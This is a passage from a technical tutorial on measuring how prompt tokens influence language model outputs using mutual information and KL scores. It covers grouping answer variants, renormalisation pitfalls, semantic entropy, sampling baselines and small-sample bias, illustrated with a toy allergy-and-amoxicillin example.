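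The second difference is that an unlikely alternative can dominate the sum when the response is long, because a long response has a very small probability. Suppose a response has a probability of 10⁻¹² with the actual token and 10⁻⁸ with an alternative whose weight is 0.001. The alternative adds 10⁻¹¹ to the sum, ten times as much as the actual token, and the score is about −3.5 bits. If the shortlist omits this alternative and the remaining ones behave like the actual token, the score is zero. Negative scores such as the one for "age" depend on such alternatives, so an analyst who uses a shortlist should at least double its length and check whether the scores stay the same.

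## Grouping the possible answers before measuring

Even with good replacements for a token, the scores depend on which outputs count as different answers. In the toy model, "No" and "no" count as different answers, so the capital letter in the cue scores higher than the patient's allergy. The analyst can correct this by deciding which outputs count as the same answer and adding their probabilities before computing a score.

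### Collapsing tokens into groups

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, call the rule that does this a collapsing function. The rule g assigns every token in the vocabulary to exactly one answer group k, and the probability of a group is the sum over its members:

P(k | x) = Σ p(y | x), over all tokens y with g(y) = k

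After "penicillin" and "Answer:", the group {No, no} has a probability of 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.9. With the allergen averaged out, its probability is 0.5225 + 0.0275 = 0.55. The analyst can group the answers before or after averaging over the replacements, because both steps are sums and their order doesn't change the result. The formula also works for whole strings instead of single tokens, as in the general definition in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025).

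Sorensen and colleagues strip the spaces from each token and convert it to lowercase, then assign it to an answer if the answer begins with the resulting text. "YES", "yes" with a space in front and the fragment "ye" all count towards "yes". In one of their questions, the possible answers include "feel pain" and "fight for life", and a token "f" would fit both. Adding its probability to both groups would count it twice, so it is safer to leave such a token out of the answer groups.

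### Why grouping cannot add information

By the data processing inequality, processing a signal without access to its source cannot increase the information it carries about that source. Here the source is the prompt slot X, the signal is the output token Y, and the processing assigns Y to a group G based on Y alone. So I(X; G) ≤ I(X; Y).

The same holds for the KL score of every single prompt token, and the proof shows where the lost information goes. A token's probability is the probability of its group multiplied by its share of the group, s:

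p(y | x) = P(k | x) · s(y | k, x)

The averaged distribution splits in the same way, into P̄(k) and s̄(y | k). The log ratio then becomes a sum of two log ratios, one for the group and one for the share. Averaging over all outputs gives

KL score of tokens = KL score of groups + Σ P(k | x) · KL( s(· | k, x) ‖ s̄(· | k) )

The last term adds up KL divergences with positive weights, so it cannot be negative, and the KL score of the groups cannot exceed that of the tokens. This holds for every x, so it also holds for the average over x, which is the mutual information. Grouping preserves all the mutual information only if the slot has no effect on the shares within each group.

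Pointwise scores behave differently. The ratio for a group is a weighted average of the ratios for its members:

P(k | x) / P̄(k) = Σ s̄(y | k) · p(y | x) / p̄(y)

The group's pointwise score therefore lies between the lowest and highest scores of its members, so grouping can raise the score for one reply and lower it for another. In the toy model, the cue "Answer:" multiplies the probability of "No" by 1.9 and that of "no" by 0.1. The two have equal shares of the group's averaged probability, so the group's ratio is exactly 1 and its score is 0 bits. Grouping lowers the cue's score from 0.926 to 0 bits for the reply "No" and raises it from −3.322 to 0 bits for "no".

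### The toy model with grouped answers

With the groups {No, no} and {Yes, yes}, the allergen's mutual information stays at 0.397 bits, because 95% of each group's probability goes to the capitalised token after "Answer:", whichever allergen the prompt names. Its pointwise and KL scores also stay the same. The cue's mutual information falls from 0.714 bits to zero, because the cue changes only the shares within the groups. The allergen now ranks above the cue, as a doctor would expect.

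Other groupings of the same four tokens give other rankings.

| Answer groups | What the grouping asks | Allergen (bits) | Cue (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token separate | Which exact token comes next? | 0.397 | 0.714 |
| {No, no} and {Yes, yes} | Is amoxicillin safe? | 0.397 | 0 |
| {No, Yes} and {no, yes} | Is the reply capitalised? | 0 | 0.714 |
| {No} and {no, Yes, yes} | Will software that needs the exact string "No" find it? | 0.349 | 0.562 |

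The rows are equally correct as measurements of the model, but they measure different things because they group the answers differently. The engineer whose software accepts only "No" is right to worry about the cue, and grouping the two spellings would hide the fault.

Rewording a prompt can have the same kind of effect as the cue. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an invented medical example in which a model assesses a patient. With one wording of the prompt, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. With another wording that contains the same facts, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their probabilities add up to 0.60 both times. If the two wordings are equally likely and all other phrases keep their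 probabilities, the wording carries 0.078 bits of information about the phrase and none about its meaning.

Grouping would also be a good way to re-examine the weak result Du and colleagues obtained with ungrouped tokens on yes-or-no questions. If their KL scores predicted changes of answer better with tokens grouped into yes, no and everything else, that would suggest that shifts in wording had weakened the original result.

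### Choosing the groups

Real vocabularies have far more than four tokens, so the analyst has to find out which ones matter. A practical way to start is to print the most probable next tokens for a few prompts and list the variants of each answer, with and without capitals, a leading space or an opening quotation mark. The list should also cover runs with replacements in the slot, because a variant may be rare after "penicillin" but common after "peanuts". Omitting it would make the allergen seem to change the answer when it changes only the wording.

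All remaining tokens go into one group called "other", and the next step is to look at its probability. A small leftover can do little harm. In the KL formula above, the tokens inside a group contribute the group's probability multiplied by the information they carry about the slot. That information cannot exceed log₂ n for n possible replacements. Splitting up the "other" group, or moving overlooked variants out of it into the answer groups, can therefore raise the mutual information by at most

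P̄(other) · log₂ n

With two possible allergens and 5% of the probability left over, the limit is 0.05 bits. With 98% left over, the limit is 0.98 bits, which is too high to be useful, and the analyst should check which tokens hold that probability. Often they are the first word of a sentence, such as "It" or "Based". Adding an instruction to answer in one word may move the probability onto the listed answers, but it also changes the prompt being studied.

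Some tokens don't clearly belong to one group. "Probably" leans towards yes, and "No" might be the start of "No problem, amoxicillin is fine". When such tokens occur, it is worth computing the scores again with a second reasonable grouping, for example one that moves the hedged answers from "yes" to "other". If the ranking of the prompt's parts changes, the attribution depends on a judgement about language, and the analyst should report both versions. It is also a good idea to settle the groups before seeing any scores, because someone who tries many groupings will probably find one that gives the ranking they hoped for. Dixon similarly demands that researchers specify the groups in advance and test them on cases they have not used before.

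Scores from different groupings should not be compared directly, because the mutual information with k groups cannot exceed log₂ k bits. Three groups ("yes", "no" and "other") allow at most 1.585 bits, while a vocabulary of 50,000 separate tokens allows up to 15.6 bits.

### Discarding the other tokens

Many analysts drop the "other" group and renormalise the rest, dividing the probability of each listed answer by the sum of those probabilities so that they add up to one. This makes little difference when the listed answers have nearly all the probability, but it can be a serious error when they have very little.

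Suppose the model gives the answers "yes" and "no" only 2% of the probability between them, because it usually begins with a full sentence. In the first of two equally likely contexts, 90% of that share goes to "no" and 10% to "yes". In the second, the shares are reversed.

| | No | Yes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| Second context | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.98 |

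With the "other" group kept, the log ratios in the first context are log₂ 1.8 = 0.848 for no, log₂ 0.2 = −2.322 for yes, and 0 for other. The KL score is 0.018 × 0.848 − 0.002 × 2.322 = 0.011 bits. The second context has the same score, so the mutual information is also 0.011 bits. After renormalising, the calculation becomes 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits, which is 50 times as much. The data processing inequality rules out any increase from collapsing, but it does not apply to renormalising, which discards outcomes instead of merging them.

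The pointwise score for "no" is 0.848 bits either way, because the 2% cancels out of the ratio. An analyst who checks only one reply can therefore easily miss the error. The 2% cancels only if the answers have the same total probability in both contexts.

Renormalising can also hide an effect. If "yes" and "no" together hold 90% of the probability in one context and 10% in the other, split evenly each time, the mutual information is 0.531 bits with "other" kept and zero without it. The context strongly affects whether the model gives a direct answer, but the renormalised score does not reflect this.

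The figure of 0.531 bits in the first example does have a meaning. It measures how much the context tells us about the answer in the 2% of cases in which the model begins with yes or no. The analyst can report it without misleading anyone by splitting the total into two parts:

I(X; G) = I(X; listed or other) + P̄(listed) · I(X; which answer | listed)

In the example this is 0 + 0.02 × 0.531 = 0.011 bits. The first term measures the effect on the form of the reply, and the second measures the effect on its content. This small total does not prove that the context has little effect on the advice, because the model may state its conclusion later in the sentence, after the token that the analyst measured.

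Renormalising is correct if the software prevents the model from producing anything except the listed answers, because the renormalised probabilities then describe what users will see. It still requires caution when the listed answers have a small total probability, since dividing by 0.02 turns an error of 0.001 into an error of 0.05. Dixon, whose method keeps the unmatched language as a separate category, lists this amplification among the errors that users of such groupings have to control.

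### Choosing prompts by mutual information

Sorensen and colleagues used collapsing to choose the best wording for a task, rather than for attribution. Their method needed no correct answers. For each of eight datasets, they wrote 20 templates, each with a gap for the question, and filled every template with the same 500 examples. They collapsed the next-token distribution for every example and computed the mutual information between the gap and the answer, using the 500 examples as the replacement distribution. They chose the template with the highest mutual information.

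Under this method, a good template makes the model confident about each question without making it give the same answer to all of them. A template that makes the model always answer "yes" has zero mutual information.

The chosen template was more accurate than the average template on all eight datasets with the largest of the eight models, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, it closed 90% of the gap between the mean accuracy and the best template's. The correlation between mutual information and accuracy across templates ranged from 0.33 for WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, to 0.92 for SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The method was much less reliable for smaller models on tasks with two possible answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the correlation was 0.70 for the largest model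 but −0.5 for GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters.

These results show that mutual information with collapsed answers can be useful, at least for capable models, but not that it measures whether an answer is right. On ROCStories, where the model fills in a word missing from a short story, one template had 5.38 bits of mutual information and 42% accuracy, while another had 5.26 bits and 5% accuracy.

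The choice of answer tokens also affected the mutual information. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, some templates asked for the letter of the answer and others for its first word. One letter template had an accuracy of 46.6% and a mutual information of 0.12 bits. One word template had almost the same accuracy, 46.2%, but a mutual information of 0.73 bits. The templates differ in other ways too, so the answer format may not be the only cause. For SQuAD and the two tasks with missing words, the researchers did not group answers, so different spellings counted as different answers.

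They did renormalise, which could inflate the value for a template that the model rarely follows with a listed answer. To guard against this, they tried each template on a few examples and revised any for which the model put most of the probability on unrelated tokens such as "I" or a line break. This check is sensible, but a reader would learn more from the probability left outside the listed answers.

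### Surface form competition

Researchers have met the same problem when testing models on multiple-choice questions. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) use the example of a question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. A model may give a high probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. That leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may win even though the model favours the right idea. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, because different strings for one concept compete for a fixed amount of probability.

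Adding up the probabilities of the synonyms would solve this, but nobody can list every way to say "bath". Holtzman and colleagues instead divided the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a short generic text, such as "? the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is a pointwise score for the question that uses the generic text as a fixed filler.

The share formula shows when this can replace grouping. The pointwise score of a string is the score of its group plus the log ratio of its share with and without the question. If the question doesn't change the shares, every synonym has the same score as its group, and the analyst needs only one of them. This holds for the allergen in the toy model, where "No" and "no" both score 0.710 bits, but not for the cue. The option with the highest ratio is the one whose probability the question raises by the largest factor,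 which may not be the most probable answer. A rare answer can still be improbable after the question has made it ten times as likely.

Holtzman and colleagues compared this score with other methods on 16 test sets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes. It came first or tied for first on 62 to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. Compared with choosing the most probable option, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33.2 to 58.0%, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of science questions.

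To test whether competition between strings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. Instead of comparing the probabilities of two possible reasons after "The bar closed because", they compared how probable "the bar closed" was after each reason. This scores the same string both times, so there is no competition between strings. They conclude that competition is the main reason why the most probable option does worse than their score. But reversing the questions raised the accuracy of the most probable option for only four of the eight models. It made no difference for one and lowered accuracy for three, including the largest model, whose accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues also point out that reversing a question makes it less natural, so neither a rise nor a fall in accuracy is easy to interpret.

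In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured the competition more directly by adding up the probabilities of the listed options. The remaining probability is the most that unlisted synonyms can have. If it is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, the synonyms cannot change which option wins. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could raise "puddle" to at most 0.45, which is still below 0.55.

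They applied this to six models, all from 2022 or earlier, and three multiple-choice datasets. When the prompt listed the options by letter and included one solved example, every model assigned nearly all its probability to the listed options. Accuracy did not always rise with that probability. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the rank correlation between the two across prompts was 0.98 or more for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. It was −0.84 for OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, so these models tended to do worse when more of their probability was on the options. Competition between strings therefore cannot fully explain wrong answers. Dividing by a generic probability, as Holtzman and colleagues proposed, helped when the prompt did not list the options, but generally reduced the accuracy of the strongest models.

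Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured the effects of the question and the answer options separately. On MMLU without solved examples, showing the options but not the question raised the average probability on the options from 0 to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only another 3 percentage points but increased accuracy by about 12 points. The options mostly determined the form of the reply, while the question did more to determine which option the model chose. An attribution with a single "other" group could give most of the credit to the list of options, and splitting the total into form and content would show that this credit was mostly for form.

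Current work handles the problem in different ways. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) relies on careful prompt design, with consistent formatting and matching spaces, and does not correct the probabilities. This reduces the number of variants, but some may remain. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) says that mapping strings to events works in simple cases but is hard to generalise. For example, a model that predicts a coin toss may write "heads" or "the coin landed on heads". The second answer starts with "the", which could also lead to tails, so no grouping of first tokens can assign "the" to the correct outcome.

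## Answers longer than one token and models without full probabilities

Grouping first tokens works when the reply is a plain yes or no, but often fails when it is a sentence, because the conclusion may come at the end and a model can phrase it in thousands of ways. The analyst can instead score the whole response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, or sample many responses and group them by meaning. Sampling also works when a model's provider doesn't reveal any probabilities.

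### Scoring one fixed response

The probability of a response r is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log₂ p(r | x) = Σ log₂ p(rᵢ | x, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

As in the method of Shilpika and colleagues, the analyst reads these values for the same response with each replacement in the slot, then compares p(r | x) with the average. The analyst must average the probabilities, not their logarithms. For the reply "No" in the toy model, averaging the logarithms would raise the score of "penicillin" from 0.710 to 1.085 bits, above the 1-bit limit for two equally likely allergens.

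The sum shows where in the response a prompt token mattered. Suppose that after "No" the toy model adds "avoid it" with a probability of 0.8 if the allergen is penicillin and 0.5 if it is peanuts. The whole response has a probability of 0.855 × 0.8 = 0.684 with penicillin and 0.190 × 0.5 = 0.095 with peanuts. The average is 0.3895, so "penicillin" scores 0.812 bits. "No" accounts for 0.710 bits of this and "avoid it" for only 0.102. The score for "avoid it" is low partly because "No" has already raised the weight of penicillin in the average from 0.5 to 0.818.

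But the total combines influence on the response's claim with influence on its wording. Suppose the prompt also includes an instruction to write "formally", one of ten equally common style instructions, and the model replies with 20 tokens, starting with "No". If "formally" makes each of the other 19 tokens 10% more probable than in the averaged prediction, the gains add up to 19 × 0.1375 = 2.61 bits. The style instruction then ranks far above the allergy, even though it has no influence on whether the model calls amoxicillin safe.

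Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, a common correction for length, doesn't solve this. It divides every prompt token's score for that 20-token response by 20, so the ranking stays the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) also point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the correction assumes uncertainty does not depend on length, which is only sometimes true.

### Comparing sampled responses

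A fixed response is the right choice for an auditor who wants to know why a model wrote one particular harmful reply. Someone who wants to know how the allergy affects the model's advice in general has to consider all the responses it might give. There are too many to list, but the analyst can sample them by running the prompt many times.

If the probabilities are available, the analyst can average the pointwise scores of the sampled responses. For responses to the actual prompt, this average estimates the KL score. If the analyst also draws the token in the slot from the replacement distribution, the average estimates the mutual information. Both estimates are correct on average if p̄(r) includes every replacement, but they still count every change of wording.

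Without probabilities, the analyst has to count how often each response occurs, and counting exact strings can fail completely. Suppose the model writes 20 responses after "penicillin" and 20 after "peanuts", and no two of the 40 are identical. Each string occurs with only one allergen, so the response appears to identify the allergen with certainty, and the estimated mutual information is 1 bit even if the model ignores the allergy.

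### Grouping by meaning

To measure how uncertain a model is about its answer, Kuhn and colleagues introduced a way to group responses by meaning. Two responses belong to the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checks both directions. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 1.36 bits. Grouping the two Paris answers gives them a combined probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, which Kuhn and colleagues call the semantic entropy.

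Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also tested a version that needs no probabilities and instead uses the share of sampled responses in each group. They wanted to detect wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that the model gives a different one each time. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping. The count-based version performed about as well as the probability-based one.

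Long responses to the same prompt may agree on some claims and differ on others. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions. An analyst could do the same for attribution and score the prompt separately for each claim.

Nakkiran and colleagues generalize such groupings with a collapsing function, which assigns each whole response to one of K classes. The assignment also depends on the prompt, because the same words can mean different things after different questions. For example, "yes" in answer to "Is amoxicillin safe?" means the opposite of "yes" in answer to "Is amoxicillin dangerous?"

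For attribution, the collapsing function should take the question as input but not the slot under study. Otherwise it could put the response "Avoid whatever you are allergic to" in the class "avoid penicillin" in one run and "avoid peanuts" in another. The class would then carry 1 bit of information about the allergen even if the model always wrote the same sentence. The rule that grouping cannot add information applies only if the slot affects the class through the response alone.

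### Calibration after collapsing

Nakkiran and colleagues studied calibration rather than attribution. They treated the most probable class as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when its test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, cannot be reduced by raising or lowering the probability of all strings in the top class by an amount that depends only on the confidence. They also prove that a small added computation could make such adjustments token by token, given the probability at each point in the response that the text will end up in that class. The link to real models rests on the conjecture that ordinary training does not miss improvements that are easy to learn.

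Each of over 650 evaluations used 50 sampled responses per question, from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many models further trained to follow instructions were overconfident. Reasoning step by step before answering made calibration worse on mathematical problems, where base models became underconfident.

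These results support using class probabilities to measure confidence in some models, but they don't show which prompt tokens the probabilities depend on. Attribution doesn't require a calibrated model. If an overconfident model gives a wrong answer more often after "penicillin", the KL score still correctly measures that change.

### How grouping errors affect the score

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that their grouping method was 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Grouping errors that affect all responses equally lower the mutual information. If the grouping model puts 7% of the toy model's replies in the wrong group regardless of the allergen, the measured probability of a no falls from 0.9 to 0.844 after "penicillin" and rises from 0.2 to 0.242 after "peanuts". The mutual information falls from 0.397 to 0.283 bits.

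Other errors can raise the score of a token that affects only the form of the answer. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Their method put the year and the full date in separate groups. Suppose half the prompts contain the word "exactly", which raises the share of full dates from 20% to 80%. With separate groups, that word has a mutual information of 0.278 bits with the answer, although the year is the same in every answer. Whether this is an error depends on whether the person asking needs the full date, as Farquhar and colleagues note about their example.

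The analyst should therefore pool the responses from all replacements before grouping them, and hide which prompt each response came from. Checking some responses by hand for each replacement would show whether grouping errors are more common for some replacements than for others.

### A sampling procedure for attribution

These parts combine into a procedure that requires only the model's text output:

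1. Choose the replacements for the slot, including the actual token, and sample responses for each in proportion to its weight in the replacement distribution.
2. Pool the responses and group them by meaning.
3. Count how often each group occurs with each replacement, and use the shares in place of probabilities in the formulas for the KL score and the mutual information.
4. Shuffle the labels that record which replacement produced which response, and compute the scores again. Repeat this many times and take the average as a baseline.
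5. Subtract the baseline from the original scores.

Sampling software usually has a temperature setting, which makes the next-token distribution flatter or more peaked. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. The analyst should use the same temperature as the model's users, or 1 to study the model's own distribution, and report the temperature used.

Shuffling destroys any connection between the slot and the answer, so any information still measured between them is due to chance. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the original data is also a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the slot had no effect.

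### Why small samples overestimate mutual information

A four-response example shows why the baseline is necessary. Suppose the model outputs "no" half the time for either allergen, so the true mutual information is zero, and the analyst samples two responses for each allergen.

| Result of sampling | Probability | Estimated mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of noes for both allergens | 3/8 | 0 |
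| One more no for one allergen than for the other | 1/2 | 0.311 |
| Two noes for one allergen and none for the other | 1/8 | 1 |

The average estimate is 0.5 × 0.311 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.281 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so chance differences raise some estimates above zero and no negative estimates offset them. Subtracting the shuffled baseline corrects this and makes the average exactly zero. Individual corrected estimates can be negative, and a negative value is no evidence of an effect.

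Subtracting the baseline can also remove part of a real effect. If the model always outputs "no" after "penicillin" and "yes" after "peanuts", the four responses give the correct value of 1 bit. The average over shuffles is 0.333 bits, so the corrected estimate is 0.667 bits. More samples reduce this problem by making the baseline smaller.

A formula gives a rough idea of how many responses are enough. Small samples underestimate entropy because they tend to miss rare groups, and *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* credits the first correction for this to Miller. In bits, the shortfall is about (M − 1) / (2S ln 2) for M groups and S samples, as *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) gives it. Mutual information is the entropy of the pooled responses minus the average entropy for each replacement. The entropies being subtracted come from smaller samples and fall short by more, so the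 difference is too large. With m equally common replacements, k groups and N responses in total, the excess is approximately

(m − 1)(k − 1) / (2N ln 2)

For ten replacements, five groups and ten responses per replacement, this is 0.26 bits, about two thirds of the allergen's mutual information in the toy model. With 100 responses per replacement it falls to 0.026 bits, but a prompt with 30 slots then requires 30,000 responses. The formula is unreliable for very small samples: for the four responses above, it gives 0.180 bits, while the exact figure is 0.281. *Orthographic depth at two scales, with English also matched for lexicon size* (2026) quotes the editor of Miller's paper, who warned against using Miller's corrections when there are about as many categories as observations.

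Researchers who measure semantic entropy face the same shortage of samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that entropy estimates from the usual ten responses are too low on average. Their correction builds on a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If three of ten responses are each alone in their group, about 30% of the probability probably belongs to groups that have not appeared yet.

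Their correction reduced the mean squared error for all five models on all four sets of questions, for example from 1.37 to 0.68 for a Mistral model on SQuAD 2.0. The true value is unknown, so they used an estimate from 100 responses in its place. *SENECA* (2026) presents a newer estimator, also based on the probability of unseen groups. For attribution, an analyst should correct the pooled entropy and the entropy for each replacement in the same way, and still compare the result with shuffled data.

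### Interfaces with limited probability data

Whether an analyst needs to sample depends on what the provider's interface returns, which can change. GPT-4 did not return probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time they published them in 2024. McCabe and colleagues wrote in 2025 that commercial providers do not always make log-probabilities available. An analyst should therefore check the current documentation for the exact model.

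If an interface lists only the most probable next tokens, the analyst can still use them by putting the remaining probability in the "other" group. An unlisted token cannot be more probable than the last one on the list, which limits the error when a token appears for one replacement but not for another. If the interface returns probabilities only for tokens the model generates, the analyst cannot score a fixed response under different prompts and has to sample.

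### Sensitivity to synonyms

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces distribution-based sensitivity analysis, a method for models that return only text. The method replaces each word of the prompt with several synonyms suggested by GPT-4 and samples responses to the original and altered prompts. An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings should be close together. The score is the energy distance, which compares distances between the two sets of responses with those within each set. Shuffling the responses between the two sets gives a p-value.

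The shuffling resembles the baseline above, but the score is not in bits. The method doesn't sort responses into groups, so there is no need to decide which ones have the same meaning. However, a change of style can also move a response in the embedding space, while "safe" and "not safe" may be close together.

The score measures how much the model reacts to small changes of wording, so its meaning also depends on the choice of synonyms. If every synonym for "penicillin" still refers to the same drug, the word should get a low score when the model handles the allergy correctly. Replacing it with "peanuts" would instead measure how much the model reacts to a different allergy.

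In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model is stable, but the sample may also have been too small to detect an effect. The opposite error is likely in long prompts, because out of 100 words with no effect, about five would appear significant by chance at a threshold of 0.05.

Rauba and colleagues compared the word rankings of seven models on this prompt and found rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.44, with 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that the method detects real differences between models, but random variation in the rankings would also produce low correlations. This is less of a concern because the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became steadier as they sampled more responses. Correlating the rankings from two runs on the same model would test for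 random variation more directly.

### Asking the model for probabilities

*PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) avoids sampling by prompting a model to write probabilities in its reply. The first prompt contains an input, a few candidate answers, and an "other" option for everything not listed, and the model gives a probability for each option. The second prompt includes four examples from the dataset, and the model estimates how common the answer is in general. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities estimates the pointwise score.

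They tested this on 500 pairs from each of three datasets in which people had given the answers. In a word-association dataset, for example, 94% of participants responded to "shove" with "push", which made up 0.05% of responses overall, so the true pointwise score is 10.9 bits. For Claude Sonnet 4 on this dataset, the rank correlation between the stated and actual probabilities of an answer given its input rose from 0.21 to 0.45 with the "other" option. The option made no difference on a dataset with only three possible labels, because the candidates already covered them all.

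The overall frequency of an answer was often the hardest part to estimate. When Woodrow and Piech replaced the model's estimates with the true frequencies, the rank correlation for the full score rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on word associations and from 0.57 to 0.65 on a dataset of emotions. Asking the model repeatedly would not have solved the problem. In ten runs of a simpler prompt on 50 word pairs, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only about 0.43 with the truth.

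All these tests compare the model's statements with human answers. A model that correctly states how often people respond with "push" may itself produce "push" at a very different rate. Attribution needs the probabilities of the model's own answers, and the study did not test whether a model can state those accurately. An analyst could check this on a few prompts by comparing the stated probabilities with the shares of sampled responses. Asking for the probability under each replacement and averaging would also remove the need for a separate question about overall frequency, but any consistent errors in the stated probabilities would remain.

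## Grouping tokens of the prompt

An analyst can group parts of the prompt as well as answers. They can sort the alternatives at a single position into classes, such as penicillins and all other allergens, or treat several positions as one span and replace them together. A span might be the fragments of a drug's name or every mention of the allergy. Sorting alternatives into classes never increases the mutual information. A span's score can be higher or lower than the sum of its tokens' scores, so scores for single tokens can be misleading.

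### Classes of alternatives at one position

Suppose four allergens are equally likely in the toy prompt. The model answers "no" with probability 0.9 for penicillin, 0.7 for ampicillin (a related drug that this model handles less reliably), and 0.2 each for peanuts and latex. The allergen then has 0.301 bits of mutual information with the yes-or-no answer.

An analyst who only wants to know whether the prediction depends on the allergen being a penicillin can put penicillin and ampicillin in one class and the other two allergens in another. The average predicted probability of "no" is 0.8 in the penicillin class and 0.2 in the other. The mutual information between the class and the answer is 0.278 bits.

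With C as the class of the token X, the two figures are related by

I(X; Y) = I(C; Y) + I(X; Y | C)

The last term is 0.023 bits here. It cannot be negative, so grouping tokens into classes never raises the mutual information. It measures how much the answer depends on which member of the class the prompt names. It would be zero if the model gave the same predictions for all penicillins, so it can serve as a test of consistency.

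This limit applies only to the average, so a class of alternatives can have a higher KL score than one of its members. "Ampicillin" scores 0.119 bits, for example, and its class scores 0.278. Grouping answers, by contrast, cannot raise the KL score of any prompt token.

The analyst should set the total weight of each class before dividing it among the members. Adding three brand names of penicillin to the list and weighting all seven entries equally would raise the share of penicillin allergies from half to five sevenths, which would change the scores.

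### Replacing several positions together

To score a span of two positions, the analyst averages over pairs of alternatives:

p̄(y) = Σ q(x₁′, x₂′ | rest) · p(y | x₁′, x₂′, rest)

The weights have to apply to pairs, because drawing the two tokens separately could turn "San Francisco" into "San York" or "New Francisco". Kim and colleagues describe how to get these weights from BERT. The analyst masks both positions and records the probability of a candidate for one of them, then inserts that candidate and records the probabilities for the other. The weight of a pair is the product of its two probabilities.

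The number of runs of the model under study rises steeply with the length of the span. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, a full sum over two positions takes about 932 million runs. A shortlist of 33 candidates for each position reduces this to 1,089, but three positions require 35,937. For longer spans, the analyst has to sample alternatives or write them by hand, as Du and colleagues did with their 600 sentences.

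The chain rule relates the information in a span to the information in its parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y | X₁)

The second term is the information that X₂ adds once X₁ is known, which usually differs from the information in X₂ alone. These two quantities are equal for the allergen and the cue in the toy model, because the allergen affects only whether the answer is yes or no and the cue affects only its capitalisation. Together the allergen and the cue carry 0.397 + 0.714 = 1.111 bits about the exact output token.

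### Repeated facts and facts that work together

Two cases with an ideal model show how far the sum can be off. In the first, a prompt names the allergy twice, and the two mentions always agree. The allergy is equally likely to be penicillin or peanuts, and the model always answers no for penicillin and yes for peanuts. Either mention determines the answer, so each carries 1 bit if the other is unknown and 0 bits if the other is known. Together they carry 1 bit, but adding their separate values gives 2 bits if each is measured with the other unknown, and 0 bits if each is measured with the other known.

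The other case is an idealized version of the earlier example, in which half the prompts ask about amoxicillin and half about peanut oil. The prompt names the allergy once, and the model always answers "no" if the product is dangerous for that allergy and "yes" otherwise. The answer depends on whether the allergy and the product match, which makes it an exclusive-or of the two. Knowing only one of them leaves "no" and "yes" equally likely, but knowing both determines the answer.

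| What the two parts of the prompt are | Each part alone (bits) | Each part with the other held fixed (bits) | Both together (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mentions of the same allergy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The allergy and the product | 0 | 1 | 1 |

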